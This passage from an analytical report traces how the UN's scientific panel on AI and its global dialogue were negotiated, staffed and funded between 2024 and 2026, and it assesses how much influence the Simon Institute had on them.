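One likely reason is that most member states had no part in the safety summits where these institutes had become prominent. The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. A text that gave safety institutes a special role would have favoured a small group of countries, and the 118 countries outside that group could vote on it.

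The advisory body's report comes closer to what the institute wanted in several rows of the table. The fellowship is the best match, but the UN has run fellowships for decades, and Guterres had suggested a digital one in 2023. The Oxford researchers had also asked for different levels of caution, similar to the institute's distinction between narrow and advanced AI. An auditors' forum would have been stronger evidence of the institute's influence, but it was again missing.

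### Who asked for the panel and the dialogue

The scientific panel and the global dialogue were the Compact's main results on AI. The panel produced its first report, and the dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. In an article for Business and Industry, Gill called the Compact's provisions the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI.

Members of the advisory body wrote in The Asset that the Compact had taken up several of their recommendations, citing the panel as an example. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) notes that both ideas were among the body's recommendations of September 2024 before member states included them in the Compact, but omits that both were already in the zero draft in April. If the ideas came from the body, they must have reached that draft through its interim report, its briefings to member states or its secretariat.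 In any of these cases, the Tech Envoy's office would deserve a good share of the credit, though no published document shows who drafted the two proposals.

Others also supported a scientific panel. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* mentions that the British government had assembled its own international group to report on AI safety. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed that the UN produce periodic scientific reports with close involvement from member states, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It wanted a separate body outside the UN to keep assessing the risks of advanced AI each year, because it feared that a UN process could dilute its findings. The institute, by contrast, had asked member states to distinguish advanced AI within the Compact. Given what happened to the early warnings, Carnegie's worry seems justified.

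The Future of Life Institute's *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI* describes the organisation as working with the UN on the Compact's treatment of AI. The organisation also made a group submission in 2023, so its claim to have pushed the subject is at least as strong as the Simon Institute's.

The institute itself claims a more modest role than writing the Compact. In its profile of the institute, Digital Watch credits it with having "supported actors" working on the Compact, the panel and the dialogue. A Luma event notice, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, praises its "neutral facilitation" of the Compact process. Both descriptions are probably close to how the institute sees itself, but neither identifies the diplomats it helped or what it did for them. Explaining AI to negotiators and bringing them together could have been valuable even if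 none of the institute's proposals survived. This role would also have limited how hard it could push those proposals, since diplomats are unlikely to see an organisation as neutral for long if it keeps asking them for red lines.

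## The scientific panel and the global dialogue, 2025 to 2026

The Compact committed member states to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. From January to August 2025, they negotiated who would sit on the panel, how often the dialogue would meet and who would pay. The Simon Institute made the panel its main priority in those months, while the Tech Envoy's office was adjusting to a new name and legal position.

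### From the envoy's office to a General Assembly mandate

In the Compact, member states had asked Guterres to propose an office that would take over the "activities and resources" of the envoy's office. They wanted his proposal to cover staffing, funding, location and the renewal of the office's mandate, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The General Assembly agreed on 24 December 2024. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025) announced the change on 1 January, its first day, and Gill remained in charge.

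The new office differed from the envoy's post mainly in its legal basis. Guterres had created the post on his own authority, so a later Secretary-General could have dropped it just as easily. The new office rests on General Assembly resolution 79/258, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Who we are* page, and a successor could not simply cancel that.

The office was now responsible for following up on the Compact, including the decisions on AI, but it still worked by convening people and coordinating agencies. Member states later gave it no separate budget for the panel or the dialogue, which became a problem.

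### Seven months of negotiation

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. An early step was a questionnaire for outside groups. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the office and says it went out in late 2024. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the form as open only from 1 to 21 February 2025. Both may be right if the questions circulated before the form opened. According to ECNL's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, two human rights organisations addressed their joint reply to the missions of Costa Rica and Spain, so the office was probably collecting answers for the co-facilitators.

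The questions covered the panel's mandate and size, how to choose its members, what it should assess and how often, what the dialogue should achieve, and how the two should work together. Dignum's group, from Umeå University in Sweden, proposed 35 to 50 experts, annual reports, quick briefings on urgent developments and fixed yearly funding from the UN. It also wanted the panel to act as an "AI Accountability Board" that would settle disputes over matters such as discrimination and intellectual property. IT for Change, an Indian digital rights organisation, asked for rules to stop donors from influencing the panel's agenda.

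The co-facilitators released an outline, called an elements paper, one week after the form closed, which left them little time to consider so many answers. They published their zero draft on 19 March, and member states went through it five times between 1 April and 12 May. Four revisions followed, the last on 17 July.

Outside experts could follow the text closely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, revised parts of its own proposal for the panel to reflect the March draft. The Simon Institute was therefore one of several organisations offering detailed advice on the same questions.

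A late change in the negotiation narrowed what the two bodies could discuss. The early June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned in passing that the Compact dealt with the "non-military domain". By the July revision, negotiators had turned this into an explicit limit on the work of the panel and the dialogue, and it stayed in the final text. Neither body may therefore deal with the use of AI by states in armed conflict, which was one of the two harms that most worried experts in the office's May 2024 survey.

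### What member states decided

The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they may set out the evidence but not tell governments what to do. They can add shorter briefs on particular themes when they think it necessary.

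The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside a larger UN event. The AI advisory body had recommended two meetings a year. The resolution lists seven subjects for the dialogue. The first is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the others include human rights, compatible national rules, open-source models and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. The co-chairs write the closing summary on their own responsibility, so participants don't have to agree on anything.

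In the resolution, member states asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates" and did not mention the office. He divided the work, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) lists four members of the dialogue's joint secretariat: his executive office, the ITU, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

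| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Member states, in the General Assembly | Set the rules, appoint the panel, question its co-chairs up to twice a year, decide whether the arrangements continue |
| President of the General Assembly | Appoint two co-chairs for each dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Co-chairs of the dialogue | Choose the main topics and write the summary; in 2027, also lead talks between governments on priorities |
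| Secretary-General | Run an open call for panel members, recommend 40 names, arrange staff support |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Share the secretariat work, collect written input, hold related events |
| ITU | Share the secretariat work; its AI for Good summit ran alongside the 2026 dialogue |

The office had served the AI advisory body alone, so a quarter share in a joint secretariat was formally a smaller role. The arrangement was also a sensible response to complaints from 2024 that the Compact had ignored the ITU's experience and that the advisory body wanted to centralise too much. The office still did much of the visible work. For example, it issued the call for written input to the Geneva meeting, which stayed open until 30 April 2026, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*.

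### The institute's study, workshops and private advice

The Simon Institute had ranked the Compact below two other targets in 2022, but by 2025 the panel was its first priority. According to the Luma notice for its San Francisco gathering, its aim for the period until September 2025 was a panel that could quickly build consensus on new AI capabilities and risks, supported evidence-based international dialogue, and had the backing of both the United States and China.

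According to the Digital Watch profile, which reads as if the institute supplied most of the text, the institute's staff wrote a study of how to structure the panel and the dialogue, and made recommendations on the design of both during 2025. They also held "institutional negotiation support workshops" on the two bodies. As part of a wider teaching programme, they ran courses on AI governance in English and French for missions in New York, gave a three-part series of briefings for missions in Geneva, and held live demonstrations of what AI systems could do.

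The workshops are the most promising item. A diplomat negotiating the terms of a scientific panel on AI may know little about AI or scientific panels, and someone who explains both can shape how that diplomat understands the choices. But the profile does not give attendance figures or name the countries that took part, so the workshops could have reached the co-facilitators or only a few junior staff.

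It is possible to compare the institute's three stated aims with the resolution.

Member states partly met the aim of speed. They did not restore the six-monthly reports and early warnings proposed in the Compact's zero draft, but they allowed for extra briefs and for updates to the General Assembly. The panel can therefore issue warnings between reports but is not required to.

The panel has to present its annual report at the dialogue, as the institute wanted. This is also the obvious way to connect the two bodies, and Dignum and colleagues had suggested much the same.

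The United Nations describes the resolution as adopted by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. That may have been meaningful in the American case, because the United States was willing to vote alone that day. It cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But allowing a resolution to pass is much weaker than supporting the panel it creates. An American and a Chinese expert both sit on the panel, but they serve in a personal capacity, so their membership doesn't prove official support either.

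These aims were too widely shared for a match to show that the institute caused anything.

There is also some tension between the institute's aims and its reputation for neutrality. In the San Francisco notice, the institute begins its case for diplomacy with what "the West" needs to do to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check", including export controls. It made the reasonable point to a Californian audience that the United States had too few diplomats and was causing needless misunderstandings with rivals and allies. But it also wanted China to trust the panel, and a Chinese diplomat who read the notice might have wondered how neutral its facilitators were.

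Much of the institute's help was private. Digital Watch describes "individual support to policy actors", tailored to their situation. This discretion makes sense, since few negotiators would want to announce that a think tank had drafted their position, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the advice was useful. The institute could reduce this problem without breaking confidences by publishing its written proposals with dates, the number of missions it trained, or an anonymous survey of the diplomats it advised.

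Besides the UN disaster office, the profile lists as a partner the UN Futures Lab Network, with which the institute ran a workshop on frontier technologies in September 2023. The profile mentions no joint event with the Tech Envoy's office or its successor. The institute would have had good reason to include one when listing its UN connections, so there was probably no formal partnership up to 2025, though the two may have talked informally. It is also unclear whether the institute responded to the 2025 questionnaire or the 2026 call for input, the two most direct ways of reaching the office's staff.

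### The panel's first report

AEI reported that the open call for panel members ran until 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres proposed 40 of them on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later.

Countries had disagreed about how much say governments should have over the panel. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a split between developing countries and the Global North over the panel's links to governments. The selection procedure gave each side some of what it wanted. The Secretary-General chose the names, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and governments then voted on the list as a whole.

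The panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026, and its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report was due in less than four months, which helps to explain why the panel called it preliminary.

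The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out just before the Geneva dialogue. The panel counted more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, and found that they were inconsistent and hardly anyone had tested whether they worked, according to TNW (2026). Many safety assessments still came from the companies that build the systems. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. It also warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act on it, as Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* reported.

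This comes closer to the Simon Institute's concerns than anything in the Compact. The institute had asked for independent audits and compatible safety standards in 2023, and the panel also gave advanced AI and catastrophic risk a prominent place. Bengio's role is a simpler explanation for that prominence than the institute's work, because he had been making these arguments in public for years. The institute may have helped create a panel on which someone like him could sit. That would be a real achievement, though the AI advisory body, the co-facilitators and many other advisers would share the credit.

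### Who pays for the panel

Member states wanted the panel to be independent but did not give it secure funding. They encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided these were public. A month after the vote, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the office, as secretariat, would apparently depend on such money, some of it from technology firms. Some experts feared that this would expose both bodies to political and corporate influence, and that the money might stop coming.

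The criticism became more specific once the panel published a report. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected that the panel had named its funders without giving amounts. The article also asked why the report gave so much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and so little to inequality and the harms of systems already in use. It noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. It did not question anyone's integrity, but complained that readers could not tell whether the panel had weighed the topics or had simply written about what its members knew best.

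The point about amounts is hard to rebut. A list of names doesn't show whether a donor covers 2% of a budget or half of it, and that difference matters a great deal. The UN could easily publish the figures.

Still, dependence on company money does not prove that the money bought influence. The report criticised technology firms for assessing their own work and asked for outside checks. The choice of topics is more open to question. Some critics of the industry think talk of catastrophe suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from present harms. An explanation of how the panel chose its subjects would help with this too.

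Some members also work for companies with a stake in the outcome. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a research director at Meta and a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank. Governments had required all candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, both when nominated and for as long as they serve. They barred UN employees from the panel but not people from industry. There are good reasons to include some people from industry, because they know things about advanced AI that few academics can find out, but the rule is still odd for a body whose critics worry more about companies than about UN staff.

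The UN does not appear to have replied in public to the criticism of the report.

### Two days in Geneva

In February 2026, ambassadors from Kenya, South Korea and Britain co-hosted a meeting in New York to prepare for the first dialogue. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of that meeting, notes that more than 40 countries had taken part in early consultations. Governments wanted practical results and a strong focus on development, and did not want to have to choose between innovation and safety. Participants also noted the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and methods for evaluating AI.

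Safety thresholds are similar to the "red lines" that the Simon Institute had failed to get into the Compact. Diplomats were evidently still discussing the idea in 2026, although the summary does not mention the institute or attribute the point to anyone.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international forum on AI at which all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres told the opening session that AI was advancing at "runaway speed" and that societies had become the subject of an experiment "without a plan and without consent", according to AFP's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* (2026). Bengio complained there about "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests", as quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses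 AI risks and disparities*.

Gill had been more modest beforehand. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that he stressed how uneven countries' capacity to use and govern AI was, and that officials described the dialogue as a complement to other initiatives and did not aim to centralise AI governance at the UN.

That modesty suited the political situation. The United States was pulling back from multilateral organisations, as Chatham House noted, and this raised concerns that China would gain influence at the UN. China presents itself as the champion of developing countries on technology, and during the talks on the Compact it had worked with their main group, the G77, to promote strict national sovereignty and a central role for governments. So China wanted a strong UN role that left each state free to do as it liked at home.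 Neither this position nor the United States' declining interest in the UN leaves much room for common limits on advanced AI, which would have to bind the two countries where most of it is built.

Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, an international standards body, told Tech Policy Press that it had become "much more difficult to reach consensus". A yearly discussion without binding decisions may be about the most the UN could have achieved in 2026. It at least lets the many countries left out of the earlier AI safety summits hear the panel's evidence and respond to it.

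### The 2027 review and a new Secretary-General

More depends on the second dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a high-level review of the Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue under their present rules. Brookings expects the review to coincide with the May meeting, but the resolution places it in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The later date fits better because the co-chairs' talks are supposed to precede the review.

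The review could therefore change the panel's rules well before its members' terms end in February 2029. It is the next big opportunity for an organisation like the Simon Institute, whose advice to negotiators would matter most in the months around the May dialogue.

By then Guterres will have stepped down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. Guterres repeatedly warned that AI must stay under human control. A successor with other interests could neglect the subject without abolishing anything.

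The office is fairly safe because it has a mandate from the General Assembly. Gill's position is less secure, since Guterres appointed him and new Secretaries-General usually want to pick their own senior staff. If he leaves, the institute and everyone else who has spent four years getting to know his office will have to build a new relationship with his successor, possibly only months before the review.
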